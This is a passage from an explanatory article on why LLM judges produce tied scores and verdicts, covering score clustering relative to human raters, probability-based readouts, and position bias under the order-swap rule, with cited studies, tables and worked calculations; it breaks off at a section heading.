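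Calculating scores from token probabilities also introduces errors. The probabilities of the score tokens rarely sum to one because some probability goes to other words, and *TrustJudge* criticises G-Eval for not correcting this. Suppose two answers both average 5 when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one, but the score tokens hold 98% of the probability for one answer and 90% for the other. Without rescaling, the scores are 4.9 and 4.5, and the tie breaks for a reason unrelated to quality.

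*Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026) tested an extreme case, in which a program reads only the first token of each answer option and every option starts with the same token, here because of a space before the number. The program then can't distinguish a 1 from a 5. In all 28 combinations of model and quality criterion, each with 1,600 items, every item received the same score. A dataset built from those scores would consist entirely of ties, regardless of how the models would otherwise have rated the texts.

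### Three explanations for the same tie

When a judge gives both answers about the tides a 6, the tie has one of three causes. The answers may be equally good. The judge may have detected a difference that the scale or the readout removed, as with the 5.35 and 4.75 above. Or one answer may be better in a way the judge can't detect, for instance because the other contains a wrong date and the judge hasn't learned the right one.

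A collector can look for an erased difference by scoring both answers many times and comparing the averages, though a small difference takes many scores to detect. For answers A and B above, the gap between two averages of ten scores has a standard error of about 0.27, so the true gap of 0.6 is a little over two standard errors. If the true gap were 0.1 and the scores varied as much, the collector would need about 360 scores per answer to be as sure.

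Averaging several scores can break a tie when the judge has no preference, because averages of a few random draws seldom match exactly, even for identical answers. In a test on 500 prompts with four answers each, *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* reports that at least two answers shared the top score on 99% of prompts. Averaging five scores per answer cut that to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, so many of the new winners presumably won by chance. A gap between averages is evidence of a preference only if it points the same way in a fresh batch of scores.

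Another test is to show the judge both answers together, in both orders, with a tie allowed. If it picks the same answer both times, it can tell the two apart in that setting. GPT-5 usually picked the better answer in such comparisons after its separate scores had tied, although the paper doesn't mention swapping the order. Whether a judge can tell two answers apart therefore depends partly on the format. A judge that sees one answer at a time may miss an omission that is obvious beside a fuller answer, and a finer reading of its separate scores won't recover the difference.

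Neither test can show whether two answers are equally good or the judge missed a difference, because the judge finds no difference in either case. Telling these cases apart requires outside evidence, such as experts' verdicts, a reference answer, or an error that the researchers planted in one of the answers.

| Cause of the tie | Averages of many separate scores | Direct comparison in both orders | Outside evidence |
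|---|---|---|---|
| The answers are equally good | No repeatable gap | A tie, or no stable winner | No difference |
| The scale or readout is too coarse | A repeatable gap | Usually a stable winner | Confirms that winner |
| The judge can't tell them apart | No repeatable gap | A tie, or no stable winner | One answer is better |

Outside evidence also matters for the middle row, because a judge that always favours the longer answer would produce the same repeatable gap and stable winner.

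The 2023 data include one of these tests. GPT-3.5 picked the same winner in both orders for 52% of the pairs to which it had given equal scores. Random picking would give 50%, so this is no evidence that GPT-3.5 could tell those answers apart.

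## Where models' scores cluster, compared with people's

A cluster of scores produces ties wherever it sits on the scale, but its position gives some clue to its cause. In 2023, GPT-3.5's scores clustered at 5 and 6, just below the top of the scale. Researchers have since published score distributions for many newer judges, and the clusters' positions vary considerably with the model and the task. Testing whether models' scores cluster more than people's requires both to score the same items, and only some of these studies did this.

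### One step in from the ends

The clearest case of models avoiding the ends of a scale comes from medicine. In the Clock Drawing Test, a patient draws a clock face showing ten past eleven, and a trained scorer gives the drawing a whole number from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) gave 597 drawings to GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. The researchers chose 100 drawings for each human score, but had only 97 scored 0, so a model that agreed with people would have used all six scores about equally.

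Of the 97 drawings that people had scored 0, GPT-5 gave 57 a score of 1. Of the 100 that people had scored 5, it gave 60 a score of 4. Far fewer drawings differed in the opposite direction. GPT-5 gave 2 drawings a 0 where people had given a 1, and 26 drawings a 5 where people had given a 4. Its scores therefore clustered at 1 and 4, near the ends of the 0-to-5 scale rather than in the middle.

GPT-5 used 0 and 5 much less often than people did, and inaccuracy alone doesn't explain this. Any inaccurate judge will seem to avoid the ends of the scale, because it can only err upward on a 0 and downward on a 5. But inaccuracy would also turn many 1s into 0s and many 4s into 5s, and GPT-5 mostly didn't make those changes.

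The two ends of the scale also differ. GPT-5 gave a 0 to 34 of the drawings that people had scored 0 and to only 2 that people had scored 1, so it could tell the two groups apart but was stricter than people about what counted as a 0. At the top, it gave a 5 to 22 of the drawings that people had scored 5 and 26 that they had scored 4, which is about the same rate for each group. This suggests that it couldn't tell those two groups apart, or at least drew the line in a different place from people. Zhang and colleagues take the same scores as a sign that GPT-5 can recognise a 5 but tends to withhold it. If it were only sparing with 5s, though, it would have given them to the best drawings.

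The other models were harsher on good drawings. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 5 to only 3 of the 100 drawings that the human scores put at 5. Gemini gave a 3 or less to about 72% of the drawings that people had scored 4 or 5, compared with about 69% for Claude and 19% for GPT-5. These percentages are calculated from the paper's figures for how often each model gave such drawings at least a 4. Some of what the paper calls central tendency is therefore severity towards the better drawings.

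Zhang and colleagues then tried two changes to the prompt. They added 30 example drawings, five for each score, in case the models lacked a picture of what a 0 or a 5 looks like. GPT-5 then gave a 5 to 52% of the drawings that people had scored 5, up from 22%, but the share of people's 0s that it also scored 0 rose only from 35% to 41%. They also tried removing the medical wording, in case words such as "neuropsychology" made the model cautious. This lowered the match on 5s from the original 22% to 5% and hardly changed the match on 0s. The models' scores were also closer to the middle than people's in a second set of 386 drawings, from Thailand.

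Avoiding the ends of the scale to this degree doesn't add many ties by itself. People's scores on the balanced set would tie for 16.7% of random pairs. If GPT-5 gave 36 drawings a 0 and 48 a 5, as the counts above suggest, and spread the rest evenly over the four scores between, its scores would tie for 19.5% of pairs. The true rate is probably somewhat higher because 1 and 4 were especially common, but avoiding the ends would still leave most of the 16-point surplus in the 2023 ratings unexplained.

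### Central tendency in people

Psychologists described central tendency in people long before language models were used as raters. People avoid extreme scores partly for practical reasons. A teacher who gives the first good essay a 10 has no higher mark left for a better one, so an 8 is safer. Extreme marks are also harder to defend.

There is a Bayesian account too, which Zhang and colleagues cite and which doesn't require the rater to be cautious. The idea is roughly that a rater is unsure of the right score and reports something like an average of the plausible ones. Suppose a scorer thinks that a clock has a 50% chance of deserving a 5, a 30% chance of deserving a 4 and a 20% chance of deserving a 3. The average is

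$$0.5 \times 5 + 0.3 \times 4 + 0.2 \times 3 = 4.3,$$

which rounds to 4, although 5 is the most likely score. Doubt about a drawing in the middle of the scale can go both ways and cancel out, but doubt about a drawing at the end can only pull the average inwards.

People don't always behave like this. Crowd workers in the 2023 study gave many 7s, so a developer who expects human raters to stay in the middle may be wrong about them too.

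### Near the top

Models usually give chat answers high scores. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, tested twelve open models as judges on 5,000 prompts, each with one answer that GPT-4 had preferred and one that it had rejected. Every judge scored each answer ten times, on a scale from 1 to 5 and again from 1 to 10. On the 10-point scale, preferred answers often averaged more than 8. Rejected answers didn't score much lower. Qwen2.5 70B and the Selene-1 models, a family trained specifically for judging, gave them averages between 7 and 8.

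Girrbach and colleagues report how often each judge scored GPT-4's preferred answer higher, and how often the judge scored it at least as high. The difference between the two is the tie rate. The table shows four of the twelve judges.

| Judge | Preferred answer higher (1–5) | Tie (1–5) | Rejected answer higher (1–5) | Tie (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% | 27.1% |
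| Qwen2.5 70B | 35.7% | 51.8% | 12.5% | 44.2% |
| Phi-4 14B | 29.4% | 62.2% | 8.4% | 39.7% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% | 33.8% |

Across all twelve judges, the average tie rate was 53% on the five-point scale and 36% on the ten-point scale. GPT-3.5's 57.4% tie rate in 2023 wouldn't stand out in this group, although it judged different answers on a different scale. When Llama 3 70B gave the two answers different scores, it agreed with GPT-4 87% of the time. InternLM2.5 did so only 55% of the time, so breaking its ties would probably have gained very little.

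The scores also changed from run to run. The most consistent judges gave an answer its most common score in 70–80% of runs, and the least consistent in 40–50%. If two answers have the same most common score and each gets it 75% of the time, their scores could still differ up to 44% of the time, so which answers tie in any one run depends a good deal on chance.

A high score isn't necessarily a mistake, since even the rejected answer to an ordinary question may be decent. People didn't rate the same answers on the same scale in this experiment, and GPT-4's preferences are the only reference. Comparing a judge's scores with those preferences can reveal differences that GPT-4 found and the judge missed, but not whether the judge's 8s should have been 6s.

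*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) includes human scores for comparison. Five models wrote feedback and then gave a score from 1 to 5 on two benchmarks, BiGGen Bench and FLASK, with close to 4,800 answers in total. DeepSeek-V3 gave more than half of the answers a 5, so at least a quarter of random pairs would tie at 5. Mistral Small gave 4s more often than people did, and GPT-4o also favoured 4. People's average scores were also above the midpoint of 3, at 3.49 on BiGGen Bench and 3.81 on FLASK, according to Girrbach and colleagues' figures.

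Experts can be stricter than crowd workers. In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain why some kinds of merchant are riskier for payment companies than others. The models then scored all the explanations, including their own, on a 0-to-10 rubric, and 26 people from the payments industry used the same rubric. On average, the models gave scores 0.46 points higher than the experts did. GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet gave the scores closest to the experts'.

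Models' scores for their own writing probably explain only a small part of the 0.46 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 scored their own texts 0.77 and 0.71 points higher than the other judges did, while GPT-5.1 and Claude scored theirs about 0.3 points lower. The average difference across all five models was 0.21 points. One in five texts was the judge's own, and if self-scores made up the same share of the total, they raised the overall average by about 0.04 points.

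Wang and colleagues had each model write only one set of explanations, so the size of the surplus may not carry over to other material. The surplus is also weak evidence about ties, because a judge that adds half a point to every score leaves the gaps between answers unchanged, unless scores hit the ceiling or rounding removes the difference.

### Round numbers

Scores on a long scale can cluster at several values. Stureborg and colleagues collected 64,000 scores from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a 1–100 scale, and found peaks at 60, 70, 75, 80, 85, 90 and 95. People also favour round numbers, and academic graders, like the two models, tend not to use the bottom 60 points.

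These results are from 2024, and the models are now outdated. GPT-5 may also have scored in multiples of five in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, where it used only about 20 different numbers. There are 21 multiples of five from 0 to 100, though other sets of numbers would fit that count too.

A judge that uses only multiples of five from 60 to 100 has nine possible scores, so if the two scores in each pair are independent, it will tie on at least 11% of pairs.

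### Exam marks at both ends

On some tasks, both models' and people's scores cluster at the extremes. *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (Alonso-Carracedo, Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues, 2026) compared four models with three instructors on 1,200 exam answers from computer-engineering students. Each answer was a short Linux command worth between 0.25 and 1.25 points. The models could give any multiple of 0.05 up to the maximum. The counts below come from the runs in which the models had the instructors' marking scheme.

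| Marker | Zero | Full marks | Share at either end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructors (average of three) | 350 | 557 | 76% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 327 | 452 | 65% |
| GLM 5 | 312 | 402 | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 232 | 367 | 50% |
| GPT 5.2 | 213 | 381 | 50% |

Gemini's marks cluster at both ends of the scale, with few in between, which is the opposite of central tendency. But the instructors' marks follow the same pattern, presumably because a command usually either works or doesn't. Gemini's marks also agreed with the instructors' better than any other model's did.

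All four models gave fewer zeros and fewer full marks than the instructors did. GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 gave partial credit for half of the answers, while the instructors gave it for a quarter. This looks like a pull towards the middle, but it shows only in comparison with the instructors' marks, because a histogram of any one model's marks still peaks at both ends.

The marking scheme made GPT 5.2 less likely to give partial marks. The model gave zero or full marks to 50% of the answers with the scheme and 36% without it. Without a scheme that shows which mistakes lose all the marks, a model may well give partial marks. Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues gave the instructors a scheme, refined over several terms, that listed common errors and their deductions, so the instructors had less reason to be unsure.

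On this exam, the instructors' scores would produce more ties than the models'. If two random answers were compared by the share of available marks each received, they would tie at zero or full marks 30% of the time with the instructors' scores, 22% with Gemini's and 13% with GPT 5.2's. Marks in between would add some ties, but GPT 5.2 spread those marks fairly evenly, so they probably wouldn't close the gap. The models' tendency to score closer to the middle adds ties to the clock scores but reduces them here, because the human marks cluster at zero and full marks.

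### When people's scores look narrower

In one recent experiment, people seemed to use less of the scale than the model. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini's judgments of social bias with people's. A chat model answered the same question from, say, a man and a woman, and GPT-5-mini scored how biased the difference between the answers was, from 1 (none) to 5 (strong). Forty-seven people then rated a selection of these cases. Their ratings averaged higher than GPT-5-mini's where it had given a low score, and slightly lower where it had given a high one. The paper describes the human results as "more compressed".

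Staab and colleagues attribute this partly to participants reading summaries of about six bullet points, because the original answers could be a page long. A summary loses much of the tone that might make an answer seem biased. The researchers had also removed two participants who gave nearly the same score to everything, which if anything made the human ratings look more varied.

A statistical effect may explain the rest. Suppose two raters use the scale in the same way, but their scores have a correlation of only 0.6. When the first rater scores a group of items two points above average, the second rater's scores for those items will typically average only 1.2 points above, because some of the first rater's high scores were flukes. The first rater's scores look compressed in the same way if the items are grouped by the second rater's scores instead.

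Staab and colleagues grouped items by the judge's score and found that people's scores looked compressed. Zhang and colleagues grouped clock drawings by people's scores and found that the models' scores looked compressed. This effect would produce part of each result. Zhang and colleagues have better evidence than their averages, because the models gave a 1 where people gave a 0 more often than the reverse, and a 4 where people gave a 5 more often than the reverse. Staab and colleagues show people's average for each of the judge's scores, and we can't tell from those averages whether people used the ends of the scale less often.

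Comparing the full spread of scores avoids the problem. Girrbach and colleagues report that people's scores on FLASK's 2,001 answers averaged 3.81, with a standard deviation of 1.10, and GPT-4's averaged 3.62, with a standard deviation of 1.32. GPT-4 was slightly stricter than people, and its scores varied more. It's an old model, but the result is still useful because DeepSeek-V3, which gave so many 5s, scored answers from the same benchmark quite differently.

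Stureborg and colleagues saw a similar contrast when they asked GPT-4 to rate how factually consistent summaries were with the original article. Human experts mostly gave 4s and 5s out of 5, while GPT-4 often gave relatively low scores.

### What might cause the clusters

Prompt wording explains some of the clustering. Example drawings and a marking scheme each moved scores towards the ends of the scale. Other changes made little difference overall. Li and colleagues reordered the descriptions of the five scores and replaced the numbers with letters or Roman numerals. Between 16% and 28% of GPT-4o's individual scores changed, but their distribution stayed much the same. The distribution shifted noticeably for only one of the five judges, the small Qwen3-8B.

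Asking for several scores in one reply can also make them more alike. When Stureborg and colleagues had GPT-4 rate a summary's coherence and then its factual consistency in the same reply, the two scores correlated at 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human raters. GPT-4 was in effect giving the same score twice, so summaries that tied on coherence would nearly always have tied on consistency too.

Recording only a model's most likely score creates ties, but it doesn't explain where the scores cluster. The twelve judges tested by Girrbach and colleagues gave high scores even though the researchers drew scores at random according to their probabilities instead of taking the most likely one. The researchers also found that averaging the possible scores, weighted by probability, matched or beat the printed scores, by up to 5 percentage points of accuracy.

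This explanation gets the direction of the effect wrong for the clock drawings. The Bayesian scorer above gave a 4 because the average was 4.3, whereas a program that took the most likely score would have recorded a 5. Zhang and colleagues ran their models that way, at temperature 0, and the 5s were still missing. Averaging over probabilities would probably have moved the scores even closer to the middle of the scale, though it would also have broken many of the ties.

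The form of the question also has a large effect. In another test, Girrbach and colleagues asked judges only whether an answer was good, and used the probability of "yes" as the score. Most of these scores were close to 0 or 1. The same models' scores can therefore cluster near the top of a ten-point scale but at both ends of this one, which seems inconsistent with a fixed aversion to extremes.

The explanations that involve training remain untested. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on human approval may have given models human annotators' aversion to extreme ratings. This is possible, but that training mostly uses choices between answers, not numerical ratings, so the effect would have to be indirect. The suggestion also doesn't easily explain DeepSeek-V3's 5s. None of these researchers ran the obvious experiment of giving one model the same drawings before and after approval training.

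The text that models learn from is a more natural source for some habits. Most published ratings and school marks are high and round, and a model trained on millions of them could easily reproduce the pattern. Stureborg and colleagues leave open how models come to favor round numbers, and Li and colleagues say the causes of scoring bias still need to be validated. For the clock drawings, Zhang and colleagues argue that an imbalance in the training data can't fully explain the pattern, because the models were not given the drawings' score distribution and the pattern persisted with balanced examples. This rules out a model copying how common each score is in this particular test, but not a general habit learned from other ratings.

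Models' scores therefore don't generally cluster in the middle of the scale. Some models' scores did on the clock drawings, but even there GPT-5 gave 1 and 4 most often. Chat answers tend to get scores near the top, and exam answers get marks at both ends. The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that models often use the extreme scores less than people do on the same items. This was true of GPT-3.5 at the top of the scale in 2023, the newer models on the clocks, and all four 2026 graders on the exam. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4 on FLASK are exceptions, so this is a tendency at most. This tendency doesn't determine whether models or people tie more often. A judge that avoids the extremes will usually tie more often than people whose scores are spread out, but it can easily tie less often than people who mostly give zeros and full marks.

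## Ties that come from swapping the order of the answers

The ties in GPT-3.5's rankings came from a rule that records a tie when the two verdicts contradict each other after the answers are swapped. Clustered scores can't explain these ties, because GPT-3.5 gave no scores when ranking. Researchers still use this rule with LLM judges, and the number of ties it produces depends on the judge's position bias as well as on the answers.

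### The swap rule

The judge compares each pair of answers twice, in separate prompts, with their order swapped in the second. The collector records a winner only if the judge picks the same answer both times, and otherwise records "equal".

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) described this rule in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, which introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions for testing chat assistants. They called the rule the conservative approach. They also described a more aggressive approach, putting the answers in random order and asking once, and thought it could work at a large scale.

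*VisIT-Bench* (Bitton, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark from two months later, is the precedent that Bansal and colleagues cite for their own use of the rule. It tested chatbots that answer questions about images, and had GPT-4 compare the answers with the help of a written description of each image. Human workers also compared answers, but had to pick one even if they found the two equally good. Bansal was a lead author of both papers, which probably explains why the hedging study uses the rule.

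The rule guards against undeserved wins. If a developer always lists its new model's answer first, and the judge favours the first answer, the new model will seem better than it is. To measure this bias, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each MT-Bench question twice, then asked three judge models, all now obsolete, to compare the two similar answers in both orders. Claude-v1 favoured the first answer on 75% of questions, GPT-3.5 on 50% and GPT-4 on 30%. Part of Claude-v1's bias was towards the name "Assistant A" rather than the position, since renaming the assistants cut its rate to 11%.

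According to *From Generation to Judgment* (2024), a survey of LLM judges, researchers have widely adopted the swap for making preference data. The survey takes a contradiction between the two verdicts to mean that the judge can't confidently tell which answer is better. A simple model shows that contradictions can also have other causes.

### A quality gap and a position bias

Let $d$ be how much better the judge finds answer A than answer B, leaving position aside, and let $b$ be the advantage it gives to whichever answer comes first. Using the same logistic function $\sigma$ as in the reward model, suppose that

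$$P(\text{picks A} \mid \text{A first}) = \sigma(d+b), \qquad P(\text{picks A} \mid \text{A second}) = \sigma(d-b),$$

and that the two verdicts are otherwise independent.

If $d = 0.5$ and $b = 1$, the judge picks A with probability σ(1.5) = 0.818 when A is first and σ(−0.5) = 0.378 when A is second. A wins only if the judge picks it both times, which happens with probability 0.818 × 0.378, or 31%. B wins with probability 0.182 × 0.622, or 11%. The remaining 58% of comparisons end as ties, even though the judge finds A somewhat better. Without the position bias, the judge would pick A in a single comparison 62% of the time.

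Multiplying out the logistic functions gives a simpler form. The four possible outcomes occur in these proportions:

$$\text{A twice} : \text{B twice} : \text{first twice} : \text{second twice} \;=\; e^{d} : e^{-d} : e^{b} : e^{-b}.$$

"First twice" means that the judge picked the first answer in both orders, whichever it was. The last two outcomes are the ties, so

$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{e^{b}+e^{-b}}{e^{d}+e^{-d}+e^{b}+e^{-b}}.$$

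| Tie rate | $d=0$ | $d=0.5$ | $d=1$ | $d=2$ | $d=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $b=0$ | 50% | 47% | 39% | 21% | 9% |
| $b=1$ | 61% | 58% | 50% | 29% | 13% |
| $b=2$ | 79% | 77% | 71% | 50% | 27% |

The top left cell represents a judge that answers by coin flip, with no preference and no position bias. Its verdicts in the two orders conflict on half of all pairs. A tie rate above 50% requires a position bias larger than the gap.

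Among the pairs with a winner, A beats B by a ratio of $e^{d}$ to $e^{-d}$, which doesn't depend on the bias $b$. With $d = 0.5$, A wins 73% of these comparisons however biased the judge is. The swap rule therefore removes position bias from the winners but adds ties. This fits what Zheng and colleagues found on votes from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4 picked a winner much more often than GPT-3.5 or Claude, but when a judge and a person both picked one, they agreed at similar rates: 87% for GPT-4, 83% for GPT-3.5 and 84% for Claude.

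A judge without randomness picks A in the first order whenever $d + b$ is above zero, and in the second order whenever $d - b$ is above zero. If $b$ is positive, the two verdicts contradict each other exactly when $|d|$ is smaller than $b$. The judge never ties if it has no bias, and it always ties if its bias exceeds every gap in the dataset.

### Which kind of judge was GPT-3.5?

GPT-3.5 tied on 47.1% of the pairs in the 2023 rankings. Bansal and colleagues ran it at temperature 0, so the judge without randomness is the closer comparison. On that reading, position outweighed quality on those pairs. The tie rate is also close to the 50% expected from coin flips and the 47.0% expected from an unbiased but noisy judge with a gap of 0.5 on every pair.

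The direction of a judge's contradictions can show whether its ties come from random guessing or position bias, which the tie rate alone can't. A judge that guesses at random will pick the first answer in both orders about as often as it picks the second in both orders, while a biased judge will favour one position. The published tables from 2023 combine the two kinds of contradiction in one "equal" label, but Zheng and colleagues reported them separately. In their test, GPT-3.5 favoured the first answer on 50% of questions and the second on 1.2%. If it behaved similarly on Alpaca's answers, nearly all of its ties came from a steady position bias.

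The direction of that bias is less certain. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) reports that ChatGPT tends to choose the answer shown second, the opposite of what Zheng and colleagues found. The prompt, the model version or the answers may explain the difference. A strong bias in either direction would make ties common.

A judge can give different verdicts on the same comparison even at temperature 0, so some order ties could be noise. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) repeated the same comparisons at temperature 0 and found that one judge gave mixed verdicts on about 21% of items and another on about 7.5%. Two verdicts on such an item disagree at most about half the time, so even without position bias, noise could turn up to about 10% of the first judge's pairs and 4% of the second's into ties.

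Other setups have no such noise. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) ran four small open models on their own hardware, always taking the most likely token. They first repeated 100 comparisons in the same order, and none of the four judges changed a verdict. When they swapped the answers, between 19 and 47 of the 100 verdicts changed, depending on the judge. A collector can run the same check by repeating a few prompts, to see how many order ties the swap itself causes.

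### How often newer judges contradict themselves

Shaik and colleagues call a change of preferred answer after the swap a "flip". They measured flips on 534 pairs from JudgeBench, where one answer is known to be correct, and 1,802 pairs from MT-Bench. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested three judges on 1,120 other pairs.

| Judge | Pairs | Verdicts inconsistent after the swap |
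|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | JudgeBench | 50.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | JudgeBench | 31.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | JudgeBench | 37.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | JudgeBench | 40.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | MT-Bench | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | MT-Bench | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | MT-Bench | 17.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MT-Bench | 19.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1,120 pairs | 25.3% |
| Qwen3-4B (2507 version) | 1,120 pairs | 44.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1,120 pairs | 76.2% |

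Most of these judges did better than GPT-3.5's 47.1%, although the comparison is rough because the pairs were different. The same judge can flip more than twice as often on one benchmark as on another, so no model has a single tie rate. Larger models don't always flip less, since Qwen3-8B flipped more than Qwen3-4B on JudgeBench. These are small or low-cost models, and the strongest judges of 2026 may well flip less.

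Position bias also varies widely among recent commercial models. *BayesJudge* (2026) compared three of them on SummEval, a benchmark of news summaries, and counted the cases in which position affected the verdict, leaving out ties. Claude Haiku 4.5 had 908 such cases. It picked the second answer both times in 794 of them and the first answer both times in one. GPT-4o-mini had 329, also mostly favouring the second answer. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142, of which 68 favoured the second answer and 38 the first, and its estimated bias was close to zero. A collector who replaced DeepSeek-V4-Flash with Claude Haiku 4.5 would probably record many more order ties on the same summaries.

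Contradictions remain common even when a judge can answer "equal". *Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding* (Draxler, Geyer and colleagues, 2026) used Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, to rank language models by the quality of their writing. Phi-4 compared two continuations of the same web text and could answer A, B or C, where C meant that the two were about equally good. The main pool contained 87,958 matches, each judged in both orders. Phi-4 answered C in 0.3% of calls, but 22.8% of the matches ended as ties.

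Each match took two calls, so at most 0.6% of matches can have included a C, and nearly all the ties must have been contradictions between the two verdicts. Phi-4 picked the first continuation in 58.1% of calls, and its two verdicts agreed in 77.3% of matches. It therefore picked the first continuation twice in about 19% of matches and the second twice in about 3%. Random choices would have produced an even split, so most of these ties came from a preference for the first position.

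### Ties between passages of unequal relevance

*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* provides a stricter test, because human assessors had already graded its passages from 0 to 3 for relevance to a search query. For each query, the researchers sorted the passages into "best", "acceptable" and "unacceptable", and sampled up to 20 pairs from each combination of two groups, so one passage in every pair had a higher human grade. Four small open models judged each pair in both orders, with no tie option.

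| Judge | Ties, 2019 queries | Ties, 2020 queries | Correct when it picked a winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 43.7% | 39.9% | 89–90% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.0% | 23.8% | 85% |
| Mistral 7B | 35.6% | 30.4% | 88% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.4% | 41.5% | 93% |

The 23.8% tie rate may be a misprint. In every other row of the paper's results, the shares of ties, correct winners and wrong winners add up to 100%, but Llama's for 2020 add up to 94%. A tie rate of 29.8% would bring the total to 100%.

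A low tie rate didn't make a judge more reliable. Qwen3-8B tied most often, but it picked the worse passage in both orders on only about 4% of pairs. Llama tied least often and did this on about 10%. The swap rule doesn't detect these errors because the judge picks the same passage in both orders.

The researchers interpret each contradiction as the model treating the two passages as equally relevant. The data don't establish this, because the models had no way to call the passages equal.

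### Is an order tie a hedge?

In about 75% of their ties, the relevance judges gave the passage they picked a probability above 0.95 in both orders, although they picked a different passage each time. These ties don't look like hedging in the ordinary sense, where a judge is unsure and avoids committing itself. An unsure judge should give the two passages similar probabilities in each order.

In the model with $d$ and $b$, two contradictory verdicts, each with a probability of 0.95 (a log-odds of 2.94), require a position effect of at least 2.94, almost three times the bias in the worked example. These judges strongly favored one option each time they answered, rather than wavering between two nearly equal ones.

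Phi-4's results are also evidence against treating order ties as hedging, because the model could have answered "about equally good" (option C) but almost never did. However, Draxler and colleagues recorded only the most likely letter, so Phi-4 may often have given C a sizable probability without ranking it first.

A judge can be confident in each order and still have almost no preference overall. Suppose it gives A a probability of 0.97 when A is first and 0.04 when A is second. The log-odds are 3.48 and −3.18. Half their sum is the quality gap, 0.15, and half their difference is the position bias, 3.33. The judge is confident both times because of the position bias. Once that bias cancels out, it barely prefers A, so "equal" would be a fair summary of its view of quality.

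The confidence figures are also hard to interpret because these models were confident about nearly everything. When they picked the same passage in both orders, their average confidence was 0.97 to 0.99 if the choice was correct and 0.95 to 0.98 if it was wrong. A probability above 0.95 is therefore weak evidence that a judge has a good reason for its choice.

Shaik and colleagues tested whether flips can be predicted from a single order of the answers. They measured success as the chance that a predictor rates a random flipped pair as more likely to flip than a random stable one, so guessing scores 0.5. Treating a small gap between the log-odds of the two verdict tokens as a sign of a likely flip scored 0.74 for Qwen3-8B but only 0.52 for Llama 3.1 8B, barely better than guessing.

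The researchers predicted flips better from the models' internal activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its output. A simple classifier that read them just before the verdict scored 0.85 for Qwen3-8B and 0.62 for Llama. Qwen3-8B's activations therefore contain information about a coming flip that its stated confidence and token probabilities don't fully show. This information might reflect doubt about the answers' quality, but it could equally reflect how strongly position affects that pair. Shaik and colleagues stress that the result doesn't show the model uses this information.

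"Hedging" is a misleading name for order ties if it suggests caution. The "equal" labels can still be useful if order ties occur mostly on pairs that are close in quality.

### Do order ties fall on close pairs?

There is some evidence that these ties are more common when the answers are closer in quality. In the relevance study, ties became more common as the difference in grade got smaller. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* reports that position bias varies with the difference in quality between the answers. The model predicts the same pattern, since the values in every row of its table fall from left to right.

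The effect in the relevance study looks weak, however. The judges tied on nearly a third of pairs even when one passage was among the best for the query and the other was irrelevant, compared with an average of about 37% over all pairs. If the three kinds of pair were equally common and these widest-gap pairs tied 32% of the time, they would make up a third of the sample and about 29% of the ties (calculated from these rates). Knowing that a pair had tied would therefore barely change one's estimate of how far apart the passages were in relevance.

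Judges flip more often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, but this is weak evidence for the idea. Although JudgeBench's pairs are designed to be hard to judge, one answer in each pair is correct and the other isn't, so a flip usually means that the judge failed to find the error, not that the answers were equally good.

A judge's verdict is more likely to be correct if it stays the same when the answers are swapped. On JudgeBench, verdicts from the first order matched the reference answer on 60–69% of the pairs that didn't flip and on 47–51% of those that did. Accuracy on flipped pairs must be near 50% if the judge mostly follows position and the correct answer is equally likely to come first or second. One of the two verdicts on a flipped pair is always right and the other wrong, so calling the pair a tie loses little information.

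In 2023, GPT-3.5's order ties were only weakly related to its score ties. This also suggests that order ties were a poor guide to how close two answers were in quality, though the scores were a crude measure of that too.

Collectors who keep the probabilities can learn more than they would from an "equal" label alone. In the example above, probabilities of 0.97 and 0.04 for A implied a gap of only 0.15. If the judge had instead given A 0.999 when it came first and 0.04 when it came second, the verdicts would still contradict each other, so the swap rule would again record "equal". But the gap would be 1.86, and with the position effect removed, the judge would pick A about 87% of the time. These models tend to be overconfident, so a collector would need to check such estimates against human labels before relying on them.

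## How often models and people choose a tie when one is offered

Almost none of the model ties counted so far came from a model choosing "equal". GPT-3.5 in 2023 produced only score ties and order ties, and Phi-4 had a tie option but used it in 0.3% of its calls. A cleaner test of the 2023 claim would give a model and people the same answers and let both choose "equal". One 2025 study comes close to this and found the opposite of what Bansal and colleagues found.

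### GPT-4.1 and the people who asked the questions

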